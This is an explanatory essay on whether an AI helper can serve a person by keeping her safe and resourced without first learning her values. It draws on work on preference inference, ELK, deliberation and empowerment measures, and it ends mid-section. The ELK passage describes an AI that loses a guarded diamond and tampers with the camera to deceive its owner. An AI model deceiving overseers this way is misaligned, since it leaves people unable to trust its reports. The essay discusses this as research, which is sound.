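# Helping people by keeping them safe and resourced, without first settling what they value

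## Helping someone whose values are not settled

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as the people they serve would want. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a guide to the work of alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives "trying to actually help its operator" as one rough meaning of alignment. Helping someone normally requires some idea of what they want. Some researchers have proposed that an AI system could manage with very little of that knowledge by keeping a person safe, building up resources for them, and letting them decide later what the resources are for. Critics doubt that anyone can say what "safe" and "resourced" mean for a person without first knowing what that person values.

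In a hypothetical case that illustrates the disagreement, Ana has 200,000 dollars in savings. She may enter a religious order, which requires a vow of poverty, or join her family's business, which needs capital. Her preference switches from week to week. She has an AI system that can look after her health, money and legal standing, but it is not obvious what the system should do for her this month.

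### Unclear, indeterminate and unstable values

One possible explanation for Ana's wavering is that her values are *unclear*. She has a preference, but neither she nor the AI system can reliably say what it is. For example, she may have wanted the business all along, and her religious weeks may come from guilt about something else. In that case, better evidence or more honest reflection would help identify that preference.

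Her values may instead be *indeterminate*, meaning that no fact yet settles which life she prefers. Suppose a month in the convent would leave her certain of her vocation, a month in the shop would leave her just as certain of the business, and nothing about her today makes either month the better test. Then even a complete record of her thoughts up to this morning would not show which life she prefers.

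Her values may instead be *unstable*, changing with time or circumstances. On Sunday she values the order wholeheartedly, and by Thursday she values the business just as wholeheartedly. A helper could know exactly what she wants on either day and still not know which day's values to act on.

These conditions can occur together, and any of them would produce the same weekly reversals, so a helper that sees only the reversals cannot tell which are present. The difference matters a good deal for deliberation, the process by which people work out what they want, alone or together. If Ana's values are unclear, she can discover them through deliberation. If they are indeterminate, deliberation partly creates them, and what she ends up valuing may depend on which retreat she happens to attend. If they are unstable, she may reach a firm conclusion and abandon it within days.

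### Why the helper cannot simply learn her values first

The natural plan is to find out what Ana values and then act on it. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of machine-learning methods, estimates a *reward function* from someone's behaviour. This function assigns each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. But people make mistakes, so what Ana does depends on both what she wants and how well she pursues it, and an observer sees only the combined result.

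*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017; published at NeurIPS 2018) states this difficulty formally. It describes a person as a pair (p, R), where p is a *planner* and R is a reward function. The planner takes a reward function and returns a *policy*, a complete rule for what to do in every situation, so the planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair fits the person if p(R) is the policy they actually follow. Even an observer who knows the whole policy, and can therefore predict every action without error, cannot recover R, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy.

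Ana's brother asks her to lend the business 40,000 dollars for a new lease, and she does. At least three different kinds of people could have made the same choice.

| What Ana wants | Reward for lending | Reward for refusing | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The business to thrive | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the higher reward |
| To be free of the business | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lower reward |
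| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Lends, whatever the rewards are |

The first Ana is rational. The second is anti-rational, meaning she systematically does what serves her worst. Armstrong and Mindermann write her planner as −p, where −p(R) = p(−R). Her reward is −R, so the two minus signs cancel and she behaves exactly as the first Ana does. The third lends out of something like pure habit. Each reading calls for different help. The AI system should put more of the first Ana's savings into the business, but move the second Ana's savings out of her brother's reach. Nothing it does matters to the third Ana.

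Watching Ana for longer does not help an observer choose among the three readings. The observer can assign a reward of 1 to whatever she would do in each situation and 0 to everything else, and the first reading then fits her entire life. Reversing the signs of those rewards makes the second reading fit too. If she books a retreat next week, all three readings will still fit. They also fit her weekly swings, because the description of a situation can include the date and everything that led up to it.

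Occam's razor, the rule that scientists usually use to choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well, does not rule out the second and third Ana. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Running any pair that fits Ana reproduces her behaviour, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Each of the three readings in the table consists of that description and a few extra instructions, so all three are close to the minimum length. Reversing a pair also adds little length, so the true account of Ana, whatever it is, has a counterpart of about the same length in which she wants the opposite of everything. These results assume a programming language that can express a handful of basic operations briefly, which seems a mild condition.

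Armstrong and Mindermann also make a weaker claim, a conjecture that the sensible account of a person is much longer than the degenerate ones. They argue that a sensible account has to give the exact sizes of people's biases and explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and nobody has found a simple way to separate wishes from errors. Even if all this is true, the sensible account may still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. But even then, simplicity could favour the true account over its mirror image by a few bits at most, and later observations couldn't widen the gap, because the two make identical predictions.

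A wrong guess can lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a theorem from earlier work on corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss. Evidence from behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. Ana's savings roughly illustrate where the half comes from. Suppose the AI system has to commit a share x of the money to the business today and the rest to the order. If she really wants the business, the loss is 1 − x; if she really wants the order, it is x. The larger of these is always at least one half, and it is exactly one half when the money is split evenly, with 100,000 dollars going to each.

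People nevertheless routinely infer what others want, and mostly agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to *normative assumptions*, shared beliefs about which wishes are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People could not have learned these from observing behaviour alone. The formal result does not apply to a helper that has such assumptions. Newer methods still depend on them in some form. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) fixes a normalization, a convention that selects one reward function from the many that fit the behaviour. If its model of how the agent behaves is wrong, the reward it recovers may not be the agent's own.

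The shared assumptions don't resolve the question Ana is stuck on. Everyone who knows her would agree that she prefers health to illness, but her brother and her confessor might well disagree about whether her religious weeks are a calling or a flight from her family, even though both hold ordinary beliefs about people. The AI system can't rely on asking her, either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite survey research in which the order of the questions changed how people judged their own values.

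Looking at how she reaches her decisions might work better. In an example from the same paper, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is better. Her calculation is different in each case, so someone who could read it could tell what she wanted. They would have to know what its steps stand for, which is hard to work out for a computer program and much harder for a brain.

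All of this concerns unclear values, and the mathematics assumes that Ana has one true reward function. If her values are indeterminate, the convent has no true reward function to infer. If they are unstable, the convent might infer them perfectly and still learn only that she wants the order in some weeks and the business in others.

### The proposal and its alternatives

The proposal is to help Ana now and leave the question of what she ultimately values for later. The AI system keeps her alive, well, solvent and out of legal trouble. It invests her savings and builds up *flexible influence* for her, meaning money, power or position whose use she can decide later. She then deliberates as much as she wants and makes that decision, and the system uses the resources for what she has chosen. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, by the Alignment Research Center, sets out a plan of this kind for people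 in general.

Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known *option value*. Ana cannot take back money she gives to the order, but if she keeps it in an account she can still decide later where it goes. Suppose her savings do 100 units of good if they go where she will finally want them and none if they go elsewhere, and that the two outcomes look equally likely now. Committing the money today yields 50 units on average. If she waits a year until she knows, and the delay loses 10 units, she gets 90, which is 40 more. This gain depends on her knowing more at the end of the year than at the start. The theorem about losses also applies to waiting, since a reward function on which every day of delay is a disaster fits her behaviour as well as any other. Setting that reward function aside requires a normative assumption, though a modest one.

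This is different from obeying instructions. If Ana, in a religious week, tells an obedient system to transfer everything to the order, it makes the transfer, and the following week she has nothing to put into the business. Under the proposal, the system has to judge whether Ana has decided or is still deciding, which is delicate when she has just given a clear instruction. It also acts without instructions, for example by renewing health insurance she has forgotten.

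*Goal inference* means estimating from people's behaviour what they are trying to achieve, in order to help them achieve it. In slides put online by the Future of Life Institute (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a machine that starts out uncertain about human preferences and learns about them from human behaviour. Such a machine might put the odds at 60 to 40 for the convent, act when those odds make an action clearly good, and otherwise ask Ana for guidance. It might leave the savings alone this month, as the proposal recommends, but it would do so because of its estimate of her goal. The proposal is meant to work without such an estimate, although the system must still know what she means by being safe.

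A more ambitious alternative is to act on what an idealized Ana would want. In Yudkowsky's (2004) *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a man named Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. Coherent extrapolated volition extends the idea to humankind. A very powerful AI would act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, to the extent that their wishes then agreed. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* puts the conditions more plainly, as knowing everything the AI knows, thinking as fast as it does, and having full self-knowledge and better self-control. A version for Ana alone would predict her *preferences-on-reflection*, what she would prefer after thinking well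 and being well informed, and act on the prediction, whereas the proposal leaves the reflecting to Ana. The two approaches overlap, though, because Yudkowsky wants the AI to "leave options open, waiting for our decision" where humanity's course is unpredictable. He calls this unpredictability "spread". The term covers outcomes that are fixed but unknown as well as truly random ones, so it does not distinguish unclear values from indeterminate ones.

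The main competing views differ on what an AI system should do with Ana's 200,000 dollars. On the *values-first view*, a helper cannot choose well, even about safety and resources, without a substantive account of what she values. A growing bank balance is security for a future shop owner but possibly a burden for a future nun, so the system has to form some view of which she is, or of what matters in either life, before it can call the balance a help. On the *options view*, the system should increase the range of outcomes that Ana can bring about, which researchers can measure in bits as "empowerment". It would then favour whatever use of the money leaves her able to do the most, without guessing what she will do. On the *deferral view*, which is the proposal itself, the system should keep Ana safe, let the savings grow in her name, and wait for her to decide what they are for.

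## The case for keeping people safe and resourced while they decide

Supporters of the deferral view think that keeping Ana safe and solvent is enough for now, and much easier than working out what she wants. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out a detailed version of this view in an appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which the Alignment Research Center published in December 2021.

The main text deals with a different problem, which is that an AI system may have information about its own plans that the people watching it lack. In the running example, a system that guards a diamond could lose it and tamper with the camera so the owner still sees the diamond on screen. Christiano, Cotra and Xu want a way to get honest answers from such a system, at least to simple questions that people already understand, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. If Ana's system shows her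 a picture of herself looking healthy and cheerful next week, she should be able to find out whether it shows an actor instead.

The appendix explains why simple answers might be enough to direct a system far more capable than its users. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. Christiano, Cotra and Xu also expect few borderline cases of safety. If anyone has to wonder whether Ana still counts as alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong, so the system only has to recognize situations that are clearly safe and keep people well within them.

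### A chain of people whom Ana would trust

People today may lack the concepts they would need to judge the distant future, for instance to decide whether an alien form of life matters morally. Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore have the person judge something much more immediate and familiar, rather than ask an honest system how good the consequences of each possible action would be.

The system considers the actions open to it and the futures that might follow. Many of those futures contain a version of Ana who is one day older. Ana looks at what happens to each version over the next 24 hours, while the system answers her questions, and picks the one whose decisions she would trust most. She can also pick someone else, for example if she is about to die or thinks another person is wiser. The person she picks chooses a successor in the same way, and so on for a very long time. The system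 then takes whichever of today's actions the last person in the chain would like best.

Apart from Ana, these people exist only in the system's predictions. The chain defines what the system should aim for.

Suppose it is Monday and the system has to do something about Ana's savings. In one possible future, her brother comes over and argues with her until two in the morning. In another, she eats dinner and goes to bed. On Monday, Ana picks the future in which she is rested on Tuesday, and she can do so without having an opinion about the convent.

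Tuesday's Ana compares several versions of herself on Wednesday. One has talked for an hour with a woman who left the order after ten years, and another has spent the day looking at her phone. She trusts the one who had the conversation, and picks her. On Monday, the system can't yet ask Tuesday's Ana which one she would pick, so it predicts her answer.

Ana is having a minor operation on Thursday and will be under anaesthetic for most of the day, so on Wednesday she picks her friend Marta, who knows her well, to decide in her place. Marta would presumably hand the decision back to Ana on Friday.

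After a thousand such steps, the chain reaches almost three years ahead. By then the last Ana may have taken her vows or signed a lease on a second shop, and she knows what she needed the money for. The table shows how she might rate the choice the system made on Monday, using the earlier figures: the savings do 100 units of good if they go where she finally wants them, and waiting loses 10 units.

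| What the system does on Monday | The last Ana is a nun | The last Ana runs the business |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the savings to the order | 100 | 0 |
| Puts them into the business | 0 | 100 |
| Invests them in her name | 90 | 90 |

If the probability that she becomes a nun is p, giving the money to the order is worth 100p on average, while investing it is worth 90 whatever p is. The system should therefore invest the money unless it is more than 90 per cent sure of how she will end up. It doesn't need to know which life she will choose, only that it is not that sure. (The 90 in the nun's column assumes that she is glad to have had the money in the meantime, which is where the values-first view would object.)

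### How little the system has to predict

Christiano, Cotra and Xu make the same point about people in general when they write that their AI "doesn't actually have to understand almost anything about what future humans will want". The AI has to keep people safe, gain flexible influence for them, and use that influence once they have decided what they want.

Gaining long-term influence is difficult, but proponents argue that the system's rivals face the same difficulty. An unaligned AI, meaning one that pursues its own goals against people's interests, would also have to work out how to gain power. An equally capable aligned system can use the same reasoning, and it needs little insight into people to predict that they would be unhappy to end up powerless. If no AI can gain lasting influence, the aligned system loses nothing by failing to. An unaligned AI would also depend on a long chain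 of successors, since it would have to gather resources for later copies of itself, which would gather more for copies later still. The aligned system has the extra work of learning what people mean by "safe" and how they want to develop from one day to the next. This requires some knowledge of their values, but far less than predicting their final choices would.

The chain also gives the system a reason to look after Ana's money. On Tuesday she wouldn't notice that the system had invested it badly, since she has eaten and slept either way. But a later Ana who needs the money and finds it gone would wish the system had acted differently, and the system is supposed to take that predicted complaint into account on Monday. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider this looking back important and admit that it makes the procedure much more complicated. They also leave open how to combine people's opinions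 when the future is uncertain and each person has to choose a probability distribution over successors. They offer the procedure as an illustration and do not claim that it is precise or even necessarily desirable.

In practice, the system would rely on very rough predictions about the imagined future Ana who has the last word, rather than trying to predict her preferences-on-reflection. On Monday it predicts that she will be glad to have the money, whatever its use, and it learns what she wants it for when the real Ana makes up her mind. The people in the chain are living ordinary days, and each was someone's considered choice. An idealized Ana who thinks as fast as a computer could enter the chain only if one of them chose to hand the decision to her.

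### Which assumptions matter most

Christiano, Cotra and Xu say the argument assumes that people are relatively easy to keep safe and fairly happy, even while the AI carries out complicated plans to gain influence. It also assumes that people will accept AI systems that mostly wait and meanwhile do "the basics" according to present-day moral views. The system must be capable of basic reasoning about what people want, and the people must be basically reasonable themselves. Together, the assumptions about safety and waiting amount to what Christiano elsewhere calls strategy stealing.

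The case probably depends most on safety being cheap. If protecting Ana takes a small part of her savings, the system can protect her and leave plenty for whatever she decides. But if she falls ill and the best treatment costs $150,000 of her $200,000, the system has to weigh a somewhat better chance of recovery against most of what she could give to the order or the business. It can't do this sensibly without knowing how much she cares about each.

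The plan also depends heavily on people accepting the wait. Nearly everyone agrees that Ana should have food and medical care, but someone who believes that factory farming is an atrocity might not accept AI systems spending decades acting only on the moral views that most people hold now. The plan has to start with some moral views, and Christiano, Cotra and Xu take them from current opinion.

The assumption about the system's reasoning looks modest by comparison, and should become easier to satisfy as systems improve. The system can keep Ana safe without assuming that people are reasonable, but whether her decision will be worth waiting for depends largely on that assumption being true.

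### Small errors along the chain

Even reasonable people make mistakes, and these could add up over a long chain of handovers. If each daily handover preserved 99.9 per cent of whatever is good about Ana's judgement, and nothing restored what was lost, about 37 per cent would remain after a thousand days.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu accept this risk as essentially inevitable. They argue that people already run it, because the choices Ana makes each day affect what kind of person she will be tomorrow. Her hope of eventually reaching good conclusions already depends on a "bucket brigade", in which each day's Ana passes her judgement to the next. With an AI system she can still change as slowly and cautiously as she might have without one, and she can also build new tools to help her think. People may never find good answers, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu argue that they can go on growing over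 many generations, and that if they still can't solve the problem, there is little hope of a solution anyway.

This shows at most that the chain is no worse than ordinary life, and they concede that it is not at all clear whether it leads somewhere good. The comparison may also favour the chain too much. Ana normally chooses among the few tomorrows she can think of and bring about, whereas an AI system might search through millions. The tomorrow that looks best over 24 hours could then look best because of a flaw she can't detect. In a footnote to the appendix, they address this problem briefly and suggest that she might do better to pick a range of possible people than a single favourite. Their main defence against deliberate manipulation, also in the appendix, is the idea that subtle changes to someone's values are rare unless somebody is aiming for them.

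### Letting AI systems compete while people think

Christiano stated the view much more briefly on the forum page *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, in a reply to a reader who worried that AI would help people get things they wish they didn't want. He wrote that he would be happy if AI gave people "time/space/safety to figure out what they want" and took actions that preserve option value. He did not see alignment as a substitute for people deciding what they value, and he thought people should also decide when and how AI becomes part of that process. Otherwise they might deploy AI just to stay competitive and have to accept whatever it did to their values.

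*Decoupling deliberation from competition* develops Christiano's worry about competition. Competition, which here includes making money and fighting wars, pushes people to become good at winning, to hand their work to whichever AI is available first, and to adopt the ideas that spread most easily. Deliberation pushes them to become the people they want to be. Christiano thinks competition will probably speed up over the next hundred years as AI systems take over from people, and he fears that this will derail people's deliberation. Ana faces the same problem on a small scale. If she runs the shop for ten years to pay for time to think, the work will have shaped who she is by the time she starts.

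Christiano would rather separate competing from deciding what one wants than have everyone pause the competition until they have made up their minds. He considers a pause a lot to ask, because people would have to stop any economic development that might give someone an advantage later, as well as any fighting. Under his approach, Ana's AI system makes money and protects her from her rivals while she thinks at whatever pace suits her. Once she has a clearer idea of what she wants, she tells the system how to use the influence it has gained. She would eventually contribute so little, compared with the system, that she could ignore the competition altogether. If the system protects her well enough, her conclusions won't depend much on the competition around her.

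Christiano doesn't expect the separation to be complete. People learn a lot by talking to each other, but they can also use those conversations to manipulate each other, and he thinks aligned AI doesn't solve this problem. He is also unsure how long people would have. In the essay's comments, he says he had imagined ten years or more, perhaps a generation, but that this "might just not be realistic". His best guess, which he calls not that likely, is that people would quickly reach early agreements so that those who decide slowly aren't at a huge disadvantage, and that some would then take years or decades to decide.

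In the same discussion, he estimates that society would lose about a billionth of the total value for each year it delayed settling space. A ten-year delay would then lose a hundred-millionth. If those years of thought raised the value of the final decision by even one per cent of the total, the gain would be a million times the loss. The estimate is a rough guess, and it applies only if nobody else takes the resources in the meantime. But it shows why the case for waiting could be far stronger for humanity than for Ana, who has only a few decades in which to be a nun or run a shop.

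### Whether people think well without competition

Decoupling would also remove a benefit of competition, which Christiano calls an important check on people's thinking. He finds the idea of losing this check scary, although he favours decoupling on balance. If Ana's cousin chose his investments by astrology, he would normally lose his money to people with more accurate beliefs. If a good AI system managed his fortune, he could stay rich without correcting his beliefs, and eventually spend it all on something that nobody likes, including him. Christiano suggests that careful people could partly replace the check themselves by noticing which of their choices would make them lose in open competition and asking whether they still endorse those choices.

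Wei Dai, whose comments inspired parts of the essay, suspects the problem is much bigger. He suggests that people may only ever have thought well because of competition. Modern standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to raise their living standards. He also proposes a way these standards could decline. People hold beliefs partly as signals to others, so the standards may drift at random, as fashions in clothes do. In the past, groups that happened upon effective standards won out, but without competition it is unclear what would correct the drift.

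Wei Dai thinks people could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value by failing to deliberate correctly. Christiano guesses that they would lose 10 per cent through "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 per cent through "hard" ones. He thinks competition might prevent half of the easy failures and few of the hard ones. On his figures, decoupling deliberation from competition would reduce the future's potential value by about 5 per cent, so it is worthwhile if competition would otherwise cause a larger loss by distorting people's values.

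Little evidence supports either set of numbers. Christiano sees little sign that permanent decline would be widespread, and he notes that many scenarios of serious decline involve violence or insecure property, which a decoupled world is meant to prevent. Wei Dai responds by pointing to recent declines in public debate and to acquaintances who became certain of conspiracy theories, though he doesn't claim that these show a permanent decline. History contains no example of a whole society that was rich, secure and free of competition, so we can't use it to judge how well people would think in one.

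Christiano's main fear about the easy failures is that people will use AI to lock in a view before thinking it through. He is inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment, though he calls such restrictions "paternalistic". They would complicate Ana's case, because a vow of poverty is a binding commitment and may be what she ends up wanting. A system that stops her from taking the vow too early has to judge when she has thought enough, which the deferral view was meant to leave to her.

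### Restatements in 2025 and 2026

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, makes a similar case for a whole society. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. MacAskill uses "viatopia" to mean a stage from which a society is likely to reach a future close to the best possible one, even if nobody can yet describe that future. He compares aiming for this stage to lost hikers heading for higher ground before they know where they are going. He and Toby Ord had earlier promoted a "long reflection", a stable period in which people are safe from catastrophe and work out what the best society would be. He now treats this as one form viatopia could take.

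MacAskill's goals for a society are close to "safe and resourced". He borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things like health and material wealth that rational people want whatever else they want. His equivalents for a society include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He also wants to keep a wide variety of futures possible, because past generations were confident about their utopias and many of these now look dreadful. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he warns that if we lock in today's best guesses, errors that people can't yet see could become permanent.

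MacAskill goes further than Christiano, Cotra and Xu in wanting society to improve people's ability and motivation to reflect on their values, and to organise public debate so that better arguments win over time. This would partly address Wei Dai's worry. But whoever organises the debate would need some view of what makes an argument better, which an AI doesn't need in order to keep people fed and solvent.

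A reader of the forum version of MacAskill's essay, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, asks when aiming for viatopia would recommend anything different from solving urgent problems one at a time, since both approaches pursue the same primary goods. MacAskill gives one example, the choice between speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to invest in wisdom and security. He thinks a society that only solves urgent problems might take the quick benefit at the expense of its long-term future. But his list of primary goods includes both abundance and low risk without ranking them, so the example shows that a society needs priorities but not what they should be.

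A safe and wealthy society might still end up far from the best future. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe several ways it could get close. A wide range of futures might turn out to be nearly as good as the best one. If only a few futures are that good, most people might come to hold the right moral view and act on it, or a minority who hold it might achieve enough through compromise. Ana may only need to reach a decision she can live with, but anyone who defends deferral as a route to a near-best future needs at least one of these possibilities to be realistic.

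AI companies have also adopted some of this language. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which appeared after the company paused some of its training in September 2026, says that AI should "maximize human empowerment", but doesn't use the term in the technical sense that researchers measure in bits. It also calls for limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, even a perfectly aligned one, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. This conflicts with Christiano, Cotra and Xu's condition that the helping AI be as smart as its unaligned rivals. If Ana's system obeyed such a limit, it couldn't reliably protect her unless rival systems obeyed it too. OpenAI therefore asks for standards that all the leading developers share.

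Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* is more pessimistic about whether people can stay in charge. "Handoverism" means planning to let AI systems take over decisions from people. Mowshowitz dislikes such plans, but he thinks the alternatives he knows of either involve something worse or would fall apart, unless developers refrain from building superintelligent AI. He discusses computer scientist Boaz Barak's proposal to keep people in control with the help of AI monitoring, and objects that it would require a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set. If Mowshowitz is right, people may not keep the final decision for as long as the deferral view needs. Ana's system could gather influence for her for years, and she might no longer be able to direct it by the time she made up her mind.

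## The case for measuring help by what a person is able to do

Under the deferral view, Ana's AI system could keep her healthy and make her rich, and she could still lose the ability to direct any of it. The options view makes that ability the aim, so the system wouldn't need a model of her values. It might not need separate definitions of "safe" and "resourced" either, because injury, debt and imprisonment all reduce what she can do, while health and money usually increase it.

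### Empowerment in bits

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for a single quantity behind several things that organisms pursue. A bacterium needs sugar, a chimpanzee wants rank and a person wants money, and each of these gives them more options. Similarly, players of the board game Othello made a breakthrough in strategy when they realized how much it helps to have many moves available. But counting actions isn't enough, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different days. Klyubin and colleagues therefore turned to the mathematics of communication.

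On this approach, Ana's action A is like a message, and the state S that follows is what arrives at the other end. *Mutual information*, written I(A; S), is the amount by which knowing her action reduces an observer's uncertainty about the state:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the observer's uncertainty before learning the action, and H(S | A) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The result depends on how often Ana takes each action. If she always does the same thing, learning her action tells the observer nothing new. Empowerment is the most mutual information she could produce by any way of choosing her actions:

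empowerment = maximum of I(A; S) over all probability distributions p(a)

Information theorists call this maximum the *channel capacity*. If we look n steps ahead, A becomes a sequence of n actions and S becomes the state after the last one.

Suppose Ana is in the family shop and can reach three rooms in two steps, counting standing still as a step. Her actions always work, so H(S | A) is zero, and mutual information is highest when she is equally likely to end up in each room. Her empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If the AI system unlocks a door and she can then reach six rooms, her empowerment rises to log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, because doubling the number of reachable rooms always adds one bit.

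Unreliable actions give a person less empowerment. Ana has two buttons, one that sends for a taxi to the convent and one that sends for a taxi to the shop. Each works nine times in ten and otherwise sends for the other taxi. If she presses them equally often, both destinations are equally likely and H(S) is 1 bit. Knowing which button she pressed leaves an uncertainty of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, which is 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the maximum she can reach and therefore her empowerment. Pressing the convent button three times in four, for example, would produce only 0.41 bits. Making the buttons fully reliable would raise her empowerment to 1 bit without adding a destination.

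Klyubin and colleagues define the state by what the agent's sensors register. *Empowerment: An Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes empowerment as how much an agent can "reliably and perceptibly" influence the world. The later papers on helping people generally use the state of the world instead. Under this later definition, a bank account could add to Ana's empowerment even if she had never heard of it, as long as something she could do would move the money.

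None of these calculations depends on what Ana wants, so they avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's difficulty that behaviour alone can't separate a person's wishes from her biases. The rational Ana, the anti-rational Ana and the Ana who acts from habit have the same empowerment if they have the same doors and buttons. The difficulty returns when we ask whether more empowerment is good for her, since an anti-rational Ana would use each new door against her own interests.

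### From Asimov's laws to an assistant

Klyubin and colleagues studied what an agent might seek for itself. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, apply the measure to the people a robot works with. In Isaac Asimov's stories, robots must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey them, and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani object that robots can't reliably apply a word like "harm", whose meaning people still dispute in court. They suggest using empowerment to express three goals as quantities a robot can compute: protecting the person, preserving itself and being responsive to the person's actions.

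A dead person has zero empowerment, because no action of theirs makes a difference any more, and a badly injured person usually has less than before. Someone locked in a padded room also has very little, so a robot that maintains a person's empowerment would not normally protect them by confining them. Salge and Polani don't claim this is a complete account of ethical behaviour. They treat safety and obedience as secondary to the robot's main job, and one use they have in mind for empowerment is helping the robot choose between several ways of doing that job.

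In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) build an assistant on this idea. In one example, heavy objects block a hallway that someone wants to walk down. A robot could carry the person to the far end, but it would have to know that they want to go there. It could also move the objects aside, and the person could then walk wherever they like. In another example, a robot controls four doors around a person. Door A is too small to get through, and door D leads to the same place as door C, so opening B and C lets the person reach every place that opening all four would. A robot that tried to infer their goal might open only B when they wanted C.

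Their assistant's reward is the sum of a reward for ordinary duties, such as avoiding collisions, and the person's empowerment multiplied by a constant. Whoever sets the constant decides how much of those duties the assistant should give up for a little more empowerment. In their simulations, this assistant helped more reliably than one that inferred the person's goal from a list of candidates, when the true goal was missing from the list.

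Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical. Five possible actions at each of ten steps give almost ten million sequences. In their trial with real people, Du and colleagues therefore used the variance of the end states in a set of simulated futures instead. This substitute is reasonable when chance plays a small and even part, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. For example, putting Ana's savings into lottery tickets would greatly increase the variance of her future wealth without giving her any control over it.

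### When more influence means more reward

Even a perfect calculation of empowerment would not show that the person gets more of what they want. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, prove a connection between the two, for a slightly different quantity that they call *effective empowerment*:

E(π_H, π_R) = expected value of Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

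Here π_H and π_R are the policies of the human and the helper, sₜ is the state at time t, and aₜ is the human's action. The future state s⁺ is a random number of steps ahead. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the average number of steps, which is about ten if γ is 0.9 and a hundred if it is 0.99. γ also gives later terms in the sum less weight.

Ordinary empowerment takes a maximum over everything the person could do, while effective empowerment is calculated from what they actually do. If Ana presses the convent button three times in four, that choice contributes 0.41 bits instead of 0.53, and if she always presses it, the choice contributes nothing. Using effective empowerment directs help towards outcomes that people tend to seek and away from options they never use. But it also makes a settled life look powerless. A nun who freely chooses the same routine every morning for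 forty years would have an effective empowerment close to zero.

The theorem also needs a measure of success. J is the reward that the person obtains on average, over the different things they might want and the states they might start from, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number β measures how consistently they choose better actions over worse ones, and e is about 2.718. Myers and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 states that, under two assumptions about rewards and reachable states, for γ sufficiently close to 1 and any β > 0,

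√E ≤ (β/e) J

This sets a minimum for the average reward, since J must be at least (e/β)√E. If β is 5.4, or twice e, then an effective empowerment of 1 means an average reward of at least 0.5, and raising it to 2.25 raises the minimum to 0.75. (The proof uses natural logarithms, so one unit here is about 1.44 bits.)

The theorem assumes that the person is *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that they choose each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the reward they can expect after taking it. This assumption excludes the anti-rational Ana and lets Myers and colleagues put an upper bound on how much a person's actions can reveal about their goal, given how much reward the person obtains. Oddly, for a given level of effective empowerment, the guaranteed minimum falls as β rises, and it is zero for a perfectly rational person.

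The theorem assumes that every way of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the possible states is equally likely, so an Ana who longs to stand in the stockroom counts as much as one who longs for the convent. The result therefore concerns an average over all the preferences Ana might have, and that average could improve while Ana does badly by the preferences she actually has. Myers and colleagues say the argument can be extended to other distributions with a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want. But a helper that used the correction would have a partial model of human values.

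The proof combines the long horizon with the assumption that some pair of policies gives every state a positive probability of occurring. As γ approaches 1, s⁺ moves so far into the future that no single action today has any direct effect on it. Ana's actions still carry information about it because they reflect what she wants, which determines where she will spend her time. If she books a retreat, an observer can predict that she will often be at the convent in ten years. In this limit, the proof relies on a correlation between action and outcome, not on the kind of causal influence that an unlocked door gives her. The limit also treats the distant future as independent of the present state. That is true of a video game that keeps restarting, but people's lives include death and other irreversible changes.

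Myers and colleagues believe this is the first formal link between increasing empowerment and increasing reward. It shows that a helper can benefit people on average without inferring what each of them wants, when there are few irreversible losses and no goal matters more than the others. Neither condition holds in Ana's situation.

### Counting the goals a person can achieve

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham think information theory misses an important part of power, which is the ability to achieve goals. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a different measure of one person's power in a given situation:

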